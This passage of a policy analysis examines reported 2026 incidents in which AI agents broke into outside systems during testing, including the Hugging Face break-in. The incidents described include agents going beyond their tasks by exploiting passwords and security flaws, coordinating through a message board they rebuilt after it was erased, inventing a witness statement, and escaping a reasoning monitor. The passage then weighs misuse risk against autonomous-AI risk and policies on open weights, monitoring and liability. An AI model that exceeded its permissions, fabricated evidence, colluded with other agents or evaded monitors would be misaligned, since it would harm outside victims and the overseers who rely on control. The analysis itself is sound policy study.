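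The evidence that the problem will grow is weaker. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". But when Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In AISI's simulations, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessor. More capable models will probably make each failure more dangerous, but whether failures become more frequent seems to depend on how a company trains its models.

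Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different technical causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or concealed what they did, gives this some support. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

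US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether it or its evaluation partner had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. He wrote in a follow-up letter that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

Negligence explains the Anthropic and Meta cases better than the OpenAI one. Anthropic's models used an open internet connection and basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found in testing that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, would have caught it. OpenAI concluded that its agents' break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to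 the news site CyberScoop.

#### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor also think both camps are partly right, but they lean towards security. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from control, which uses measures outside the model such as isolation and monitoring. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. They don't consider control a solved problem, because agents will get better at defeating it unless research keeps pace.

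They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. In their view, people should identify the specific harms an agent could do, most urgently cyberattack, and build defences against each. These defences would also work against criminals, whereas neither alignment nor control stops a malicious user who has a capable model.

The essay revises the pair's 2025 argument that AI would spread gradually, like other technologies, and that companies and institutions could keep it under control. They now write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and therefore how quickly it could advance in a field such as hacking.

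They still believe that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it does serious harm, but the incidents they cite only partly support this. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in within days because the victim noticed it, while the other companies mostly found their cases by searching afterwards. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days even though the model did not try to hide it. These agents were poor at concealment, but many did not need to conceal their actions well to escape notice.

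Their main policy conclusion is that companies should be liable for what their agents do, including during internal development and testing. As The Indian Express summarises the reasoning, companies would have a stronger incentive to invest in control if they had to pay for ignoring basic safety rules. The Pulse of NH reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

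Liability would suit these incidents in one respect, since the companies can prevent them far more easily than the victims can. But a victim can sue only if it knows what happened and who was responsible. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed an intrusion. Without a duty to inform victims, companies would probably face claims mainly for incidents that others discovered.

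### Whether the agents acted of their own volition

Some experts object to saying that the agents "went rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She considers this a form of reward hacking, an old problem in which a system achieves its literal goal by a shortcut its designers did not intend. She argues that the term "rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incidents possible. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

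Ramarao Kanneganti, an executive at Aganitha AI, makes a similar point in The New Indian Express with the example of an agent that has to clean a house and may enter only by the front door. If the door is locked, a simple system stops, while a more capable one looks for a spare key. It does this to finish the job, not to break the rules, but it goes further than its owner expected. Similarly, Fortune (2026) quotes one of Hugging Face's own investigators as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

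The evidence largely supports the claim that the agents had no independent agenda. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI also traced the behaviour to persistence with the task. The claim that the agents merely did as they were told is harder to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement even though nobody had asked it to hack anything. At Hugging Face, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so they had taken on goals from other agents in addition to the one OpenAI had given them, although these new goals still concerned the test.

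None of these incidents amounts to resistance to human control. The Indian Express suggests that a claim of resistance would require agents that pursued their own goals, resisted attempts to stop them or repeatedly broke through controls meant to contain them. Only the last has some support, because OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company erased it. But the staff who erased it did not understand what it was, so the agents did not defeat a deliberate attempt to stop them communicating.

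The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as it suits them, calling it autonomous and hard to control when the harm is spectacular but a tool that a customer misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Her criticism has some merit, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed reports that describe the companies' own errors as well as their models' behaviour.

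### What a regulator needs to know

The dispute over volition makes little difference to most rules a regulator might write. A requirement to isolate test machines, monitor running agents or notify victims promptly would apply equally to a scheming agent and to one that took its task too literally. Neither the alignment reading nor the security reading requires hostile intent, and neither does the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which depends only on whether anyone directed the action.

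Criminal law is the main exception, because serious offences usually depend on a person's state of mind. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls the July incidents "in a sense" AI's "first felony", and the ethical hacker Marc Rogers, who says a human who did the same would face vigorous prosecution. But a court can't imprison a model, and it would be difficult to show that an employee intended the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

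A regulator needs to know whether the behaviour would persist under different conditions, because the remedy depends on it. Anthropic's reruns show how to investigate this without determining a model's intent. When the researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented its intrusion. Mythos 5 ignored all but unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Clearer warnings would probably not be enough for such a model, and its developer would need to change the training or rely on controls that work whatever the model concludes.

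According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. This is much better access than the six days at OpenAI, but the investigators depended on the company's consent in both cases.

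## Arguments about which threat deserves priority

Officials, funders and companies have to divide their effort between criminal misuse of AI and autonomous AI systems long before the evidence is complete. A full investigation of why AI agents attacked an outsider, for example, can occupy specialists for months, when a government might have used them to look for criminals who use AI. People who put misuse first tend to argue from what has already happened, while those who put autonomous systems first tend to argue from how bad the worst outcome could be.

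### The case for putting misuse first

Those who would give misuse priority argue that malicious people certainly exist, that their attacks have precedents, that researchers can measure how much AI helps them, and that police and non-proliferation bodies already have ways to stop them. If all four claims are true, money spent on preventing misuse reduces a known danger with existing methods.

Nobody disputes that malicious people exist. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's panel of AI experts expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. But thieves want money, and few would gain from a massacre. An argument about catastrophe depends on there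 being people who want mass deaths and could cause them. Such people are much rarer, though one might be enough. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive for a biological attack but not the skill, and AI might supply part of what such a group lacks.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest danger from human use of advanced AI, partly because wars have often turned new technology to destructive ends, whereas no AI system has ever taken over. This argument only partly supports a focus on private attackers, because Martin counts as misuse any catastrophe that people cause through their own decisions, so conflict between states features heavily. He puts terrorist use of AI-enhanced weapons under "decay", a category he considers highly plausible but generally less severe. He says his ratings reflect initial intuition.

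Most recorded cases of private misuse are theft, fraud and extortion. Predicting an AI-assisted pandemic therefore means extrapolating from small events to a huge one, as does predicting an AI takeover from the break-in at Hugging Face. A defender of the misuse case could answer that a deliberate epidemic would combine steps people have taken before, such as growing a pathogen and releasing it. A takeover would require an AI system to keep power against determined resistance, which nobody has seen. This difference is real but smaller than it was before 2026, when break-ins by AI systems acting without instructions were still largely hypothetical.

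Measurements of uplift are useful, but they don't translate directly into risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what they would conclude if researchers repeated the laboratory trial with novices and found that AI made success five times as likely. The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would then be only twice as likely, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and secrecy. After seeing the real trial's result, most of them slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together, so this kind of evidence can settle some disagreements. Such evidence now exists for the threat from autonomous AI too, since AISI has measured how often models attack outsiders without being asked.

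Police can arrest a gang and suppliers can refuse to sell it materials, but both may act too slowly. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 US national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. Many also thought the government lacked the technical expertise to judge AI for itself.

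The existence of police and intelligence agencies can be an argument against prioritizing misuse. If thousands of officers already work on terrorism, one more specialist may achieve less there than in the much smaller field that studies how to control AI systems. The counterargument is that few of those officers know much about AI, so a specialist who joins them might make a large difference. Both arguments are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the agency.

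### The case for putting autonomous systems first

The opposing case, that autonomous AI deserves priority, also has four main claims: the harm could be permanent and global, the threat of punishment does not deter software, there may be little warning, and the number of capable systems grows as companies deploy more of them.

The claim about permanence depends on power-seeking. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue, like Carlsmith, that power would be useful for almost any goal of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people in virtually every mental ability. People might therefore permanently lose control if the system's goals differed from its designers' goals. By contrast, survivors of a terrorist attack can usually rebuild.

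Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that extreme power may not be much more useful than a moderate amount. A system may do better by working directly on its task, and trying to seize control has drawbacks. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They add that some open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no point at which more resources stop being useful, unlike "have fun tonight", which needs only limited resources. A system could also pursue power alongside more direct methods, just as people drink water to stay alive and still look after their health in other ways.

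They also consider whether AGI might be a bundle of learned habits with no overall goal. They answer that training selects habits that work, which may include habits of acquiring power, and they expect anything that deserves to be called AGI to be able to plan.

These replies show that the objections are not decisive, but the replies assume a system far more capable than people. The agents at Hugging Face had goals about a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted power after it ended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves claim only that the argument is credible given current research, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

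Nobody can imprison a model, but the threat of a penalty can make its developer more careful if managers fear the penalty more than losing to a competitor. The threat of prison does not deter every human attacker either, since some expect to die in the attack.

In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 5% of practitioners were very confident and 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede a system with human-level ability in every field, while 39% were sceptical. The incidents of 2026 give some support to those who expect warning, since they revealed a problem while the harm was still modest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters expected warning events like these to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

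Warnings help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a widely shared view that no process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. Asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% of respondents said this depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. A secret human plot might also give no warning, so short notice is not a clear reason to prioritise either threat.

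Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing serious uninstructed harm on any one task. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day should expect one such event about every three years. If it runs 10 million tasks a day, it should expect one every day, even though the chance of harm on each task is the same.

This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but developers can reduce it. Newer Claude models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did when Anthropic recreated one of its incidents. Growth in the number of agents helps defenders as well as attackers. Many small failures do not add up to a catastrophe unless some of them can spread or happen together. The reply is that they can, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also influenced one another.

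### Engineered pandemics

The severity of the worst case would clearly favour putting autonomous systems first if misuse could never kill more than a few thousand people. An engineered pandemic could kill more than that, because it could cross borders before anyone had identified the first cases and its creator would not have to keep control of it.

The most direct forecasts come from a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

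Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, these estimates would imply 300 expected deaths a year at the baseline and 1,500 with the more capable models. The true figures would be higher, because some epidemics would kill far more. But the forecasts are opinions about a very rare kind of event, and they do not isolate the danger from malicious private groups, because a "human-caused" epidemic could also start with a government programme or a laboratory accident.

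The argument that AI takeover deserves priority because it could be permanent is partly right. A pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave enough survivors to restore governments and science. A hostile AI system, unlike a virus, might plan to prevent that recovery. Permanent harm is therefore more plausible from a takeover than from a pandemic, but this doesn't make a takeover more likely to happen.

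### Expected losses

Advocates often compare rare disasters by multiplying each one's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. Its last two rows differ only in the probability of extinction.

| Illustrative event | Chance each year | Deaths | Expected deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large terrorist attack with AI | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
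| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Autonomous system kills everyone | 1 in 40 million | 8 billion | 200 |
| Autonomous system kills everyone | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

An event that kills all 8 billion people therefore matches the terrorist attack in expected deaths if its yearly probability is 1 in 40 million, or about 1 in 500,000 over an 80-year lifetime. Most people who take the danger seriously think the probability is far higher. Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% by 2070, for example, works out at roughly 40,000 times the break-even point, although he was estimating humanity's permanent loss of power, which need not kill everyone. The difference grows further if the calculation includes people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries.

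Critics reject the calculation because the result depends almost entirely on a probability nobody knows how to estimate. Researchers can check an estimated 2% chance of a large attack against decades of terrorism records, but they have no record of AI takeovers. No institution could observe enough years to test a forecast of 1 in 40 million.

People's answers also change with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, which is roughly the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million. The first probability would make an autonomous catastrophe by far the largest entry in the table, while the second would put it below the terrorist attack.

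The same method would also give priority to any story that ends in extinction, unless someone can prove that its probability is below 1 in 40 million. Someone could just as easily imagine that delaying AI development would leave humanity defenceless against some other disaster, and the calculation would then recommend the opposite policy. Although the calculation produces a precise number, it offers little guidance without a way to rank such stories.

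There is a good reply to part of this criticism. A government that spends nothing on autonomous systems has also judged the probability, even if it never writes down a figure. 1 in 40 million is so low that nobody needs a precise estimate to think the true figure may be higher. A critic who says the danger is too small to matter needs to be very confident of that.

But even correct estimates of both losses would not be enough to decide how to divide a budget, because that also depends on how much each measure reduces the danger. In the table, a programme that prevented a tenth of the terrorist attacks would save 20 expected lives a year. A programme against extinction would save as many if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in 400 million, but nobody could tell whether it had. Officials can more easily judge whether a measure would have stopped a past incident, though that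 is a much narrower test.

#### The Breakthrough Journal critique

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues more broadly against "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, but they came to distrust precise-looking estimates of catastrophe through their experience in disputes about environmental risk. They recommend examining each step on the path to disaster, and expect the new dangers to be much more like old ones than people generally admit.

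They apply this to a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are not enough usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why a system able to take over industry for that purpose could not also build more warheads. This is a fair criticism of the scenario. Extinction is also a strange threshold for policy, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be worth preventing even if humanity survived.

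The essay is less convincing when it calls the concept of misalignment incoherent. It objects that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it hacks a website that nobody told it to hack. The definitions from Shah and colleagues separate these cases, because a user asked for the harm in the first and nobody did in the second. The essay's point that people disagree about what AI should do is stronger, but a developer does not have to resolve that disagreement to know that its model should stay out of another company's servers.

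Their main argument for putting misuse first is that dangerous misalignment has appeared only in tests, and not in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. This largely agrees with what developers and AISI have reported, although the test incidents had real victims. They conclude that fear of autonomous systems has diverted attention from "the far more obvious risks" of how people might use the technology. Misuse is easier to recognise, but that does not necessarily make it the larger risk.

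Some AI specialists share these doubts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes selected answers to a question asking for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One respondent named the belief that it comes from "rogue AI" rather than slow damage to society, such as rising inequality. Another was more worried about unethical corporations. These answers show that the view exists, but not how common it is. Neither supports concentrating on terrorists, since both respondents had other dangers in mind.

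### Surveys that ask about both threats

In several surveys, misuse worries respondents more than autonomous systems do. The questions differ, though, and most do not separate private attackers from governments.

| Survey | Respondents | Misuse | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 data | 1,345 AI researchers for this question | 73% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups | Under 71% had that much concern about badly set goals |
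| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts, each rating risks in their own field | 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks | About 17% from misalignment |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 US security practitioners | 72% put adversarial misuse among their top three threats | 39% chose people gradually giving up agency to AI |

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. One was AI "letting dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses. This is unusually close to the danger from non-state actors, because authoritarian rulers had a separate entry. Both scenarios reached 73%. Another scenario, a powerful AI system whose goals people had not set correctly, was not among the five of greatest concern, the lowest of which reached 71%.

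The same researchers gave loss of control a high probability when the organisers asked about it directly. The median estimate among 661 respondents was a 10% chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A broader version of the question, about any future AI advances, went to 1,321 other respondents, whose median was only 5%. The broader estimate should be at least as high, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. The organisers did not ask for the chance of extinction through misuse, so the survey does not show which of the two worst cases respondents considered more likely.

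The AI Impacts respondents also thought future systems were more likely to behave unexpectedly than to seek power. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of 11 traits with a median answer below an even chance. A majority called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and the organisers warn that expertise in AI does not imply skill at forecasting.

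*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from large companies, staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers.

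The experts' 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks has a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%, so its lead over misalignment is not decisive. The estimate also covers weapons that states develop or use. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", which can cause harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. The estimates fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for misalignment when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume practical, cost-effective precautions.

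These numbers look alarming partly because they use a broad definition of catastrophe. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Earlier forecasting tournaments set a much higher threshold. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that such tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. The Persuasion Tournament also produced an estimate of roughly 3% for the probability of human extinction from AI this century.

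Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to rank threats to US national security, and many of the respondents had spent years thinking about hostile states. Adversarial misuse, which the questionnaire illustrated with AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, includes misuse by those states. The other answer in the table, passive loss of control, refers to people gradually handing decisions over to AI rather than to an AI agent breaking into servers. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

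The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so people who already cared about AI policy may have been more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. Responses closed on 15 July 2026, one day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the results cannot show whether the summer's incidents changed anyone's ranking.

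According to Martin, researchers surveyed in 2019 attributed about 40% of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI to war, misuse and "other" scenarios, going by the median answers. The remaining scenarios included superintelligence. The researchers' median confidence in these estimates was only 2 out of 7. Existential catastrophe is also a much narrower subject than national security or harm in the next five years, and focusing on it gives more weight to dangers that might be permanent.

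#### Forecasts of smaller disasters

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about less extreme events. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 35% among the general public.

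When the institute asked about causes, the most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon was in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents. These answers need not contradict the surveys that put misuse first, because most cyberattacks are misuse too. But an infrastructure error may involve neither an attacker nor significant action by an AI system, so the forecast supports attention to ordinary accidents at least as much as it supports either side of the debate.

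### How the answer depends on timing

Some disagreements about priority are disagreements about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects slow progress has more reason to concentrate on criminals, who can do harm with existing models, than on an AI takeover, which requires systems that may not arrive for decades. Martin likewise considers cyberattacks and biological weapons the most worrying AI-enhanced weapons in the near term, partly because AI can assist with them through software alone.

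Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also thought the risk depended on the speed of AI progress. If progress was slow, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, these figures rose to 5% and 10%. The institute did not divide the increase between misuse and autonomous systems. Faster progress would give terrorists better tools and also make AI systems harder to control, so expecting rapid progress does not settle which threat deserves priority.

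Progress against the threat of autonomous AI could also make human misuse a more important threat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI reliably pursuing its operators' goals would remove one route to catastrophe but give those operators enormous power. If several people had access, any of them might try to use it to dominate the rest, which they could not do with a system that ignored its operators.

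## Measures that reduce one threat and may increase the other

An AI agent that always did what its user wanted would have stayed out of the hospital's servers in the route-planning case, because the delivery company did not want it there. In the ransom case, the same obedience would have made the agent more useful to the gang. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this conflict affects much of the technical work on AI safety. Policies on who may use powerful AI can also reduce one threat while increasing the other.

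### Why a reliable system can help an attacker

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, for AGI far more capable than people, research that makes a takeover less likely may make the same system more dangerous if malicious people operate it. A misaligned system might take control from humanity, but one that reliably pursued its operators' goals would pursue malicious goals too. Deliberate misuse on a catastrophic scale requires a system that is at least partly aligned, because an operator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions.

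They do not consider this conflict necessary in principle, because it depends largely on whose wishes the system follows. If designers aligned it with the interests of everyone it could harm, a gang could not use it to attack a hospital without going against its goals. A system with fixed, harmless goals would also be harder to redirect than one that adopts whatever its operator currently wants, although it might become misaligned as people's wishes changed. Partial alignment might prevent both catastrophes, but it might also produce a system obedient enough to be used in an attack and still likely to escape control.

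Current techniques for controlling how AI models behave may also help malicious actors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. A variant called constitutional AI uses another model's judgements. Both usually aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including criminals, while training for harmlessness teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. But a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. The 2022 paper "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could also make harmful systems easier to train. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, has a similar drawback, because someone who stole the model could change its behaviour too.

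Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about control measures outside the model and about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone manipulates its input. They examined only a few techniques and call their conclusions speculative. They don't recommend abandoning alignment, since it may reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of misuse.

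Some evidence from current models fits their argument. The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to check its exaggerated claims, so a more honest model would have served them better. But misbehaviour does not always hinder criminals. An agent that uses any password it finds is dangerous when it acts without direction, and it is also useful to a gang. Training it not to enter other people's systems without permission, even when its user wants it to, would reduce both threats as long as nobody removed that training.

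### Restricting open-weight release

Restricting the release of weights would reduce misuse by keeping the developer's filters and account bans in place. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They think public release of such a model may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Their reasons are that terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons and that nobody can reverse the release.

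The effect on autonomous systems is less certain. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply safety controls that a provider would otherwise handle. If the delivery company had downloaded its model, no vendor could have noticed the agent's behaviour over the weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that one person could deliberately release a capable agent with instructions to survive and spread. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open models allow independent researchers with little money to study alignment. Restricting open models could slow the research needed to make autonomous systems safer.

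Some of the best-known critics of open weights do not want a general ban. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic published a report in late September 2026 arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks. Two months earlier, Amodei had written in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have commercial interests in the issue, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to those who want to run their own.

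Other opponents of restriction are more concerned about government power. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that limits on open models currently endanger innovation and liberty more than the models endanger security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in the MIT Technology Review article, thinks the clearest argument for openness is preventing a mass concentration of power.

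Restriction by one country also faces a practical objection, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He wants the United States to build safer open models rather than leave the field to China. An American limit on releases would not stop a gang from downloading GLM-5.3. In July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models, but that would not stop the gang either. China might impose its own limits. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

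The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests giving leading American developers the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The think tank admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The evaluators would also have to judge what a model could do after someone had retrained it, and the release could not be undone if they were wrong.

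### Keeping the most capable models in few hands

Broader restrictions would leave the most capable models with a handful of companies or governments. Officials could supervise them more easily, and criminals would have fewer places from which to obtain or steal a model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to people who expect superintelligence. They oppose it because they consider AI a powerful but ordinary technology, whose main dangers come from people using it for their own ends.

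One objection to concentrating AI development in a few companies is that it creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. If thousands of products relied on one AI model, an attacker could exploit the same weakness in all of them. The products might also share a tendency to exceed their instructions, and only the developers' own researchers would have the deep access needed to study it.

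Concentration can also increase misuse, because the people in charge of a model do not have to get past its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that designers could retrain an AGI to serve their own aims, or that a government could force them to. A private company whose leaders retrained an AGI for their own aims would be a malicious non-state actor much more capable than a criminal gang. Restricting access keeps weak attackers out but does not prevent misuse by the people who control the model.

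Hendrycks and colleagues reject the most extreme form of centralization, a single national project to build superintelligence, which a commission that advises the US Congress has suggested. They argue that China would see the site by satellite and act before learning whether the project had succeeded. Officials in a race might also accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they feared defeat more. The paper's alternative leaves advanced AI with several competing powers while denying dangerous capabilities to terrorists. This avoids a single winner but could still leave a few companies with enormous power.

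The best reason for caution about wide access is that a government can delay a model's release and allow it later, but it cannot recall the copies after release. This reason is not decisive, because restricting access could help a company or government gain overwhelming power, which might be just as difficult to undo.

### Checking customers and monitoring accounts

A vendor can check who is asking for a capability instead of withholding it from everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "know-your-customer" checks like those that suppliers of hazardous biological materials use. A virologist who proves a legitimate need could get help that the vendor would deny to an anonymous account. The vendor could also ban someone who tried to get around the safeguards, and that person would have to pass another identity check to return.

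Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list such checks among measures that probably reduce one risk without increasing the other. They cite a proposal for companies that rent out computing power, which is particularly relevant to autonomous systems because an escaped agent would need somewhere to run. But Hendrycks and colleagues' version would also let vendors remove some safeguards for business customers. The delivery company would pass any identity check, and its agent might do more damage without those safeguards. Checks are more clearly useful against both threats if verified customers' agents remain under supervision.

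Monitoring also has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because each step looks harmless and the attacker's own software combines them. A vendor could give the model more context, such as the customer's search history, but this would create a new store of private data that thieves could target. It would also give AI systems wider access and more authority to decide what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety measures of this kind could make powerful AI systems harder to control.

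In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) finds safeguards on hosted models modestly effective but doubts that vendors can stop skilled attackers, who can turn to open models. He therefore recommends concentrating on the consequences of misuse. He also wants trustworthy suppliers of both hosted and open models, since anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider with their data. Customer checks can still stop careless or unskilled criminals, who may far outnumber skilled ones.

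### Giving defenders early access

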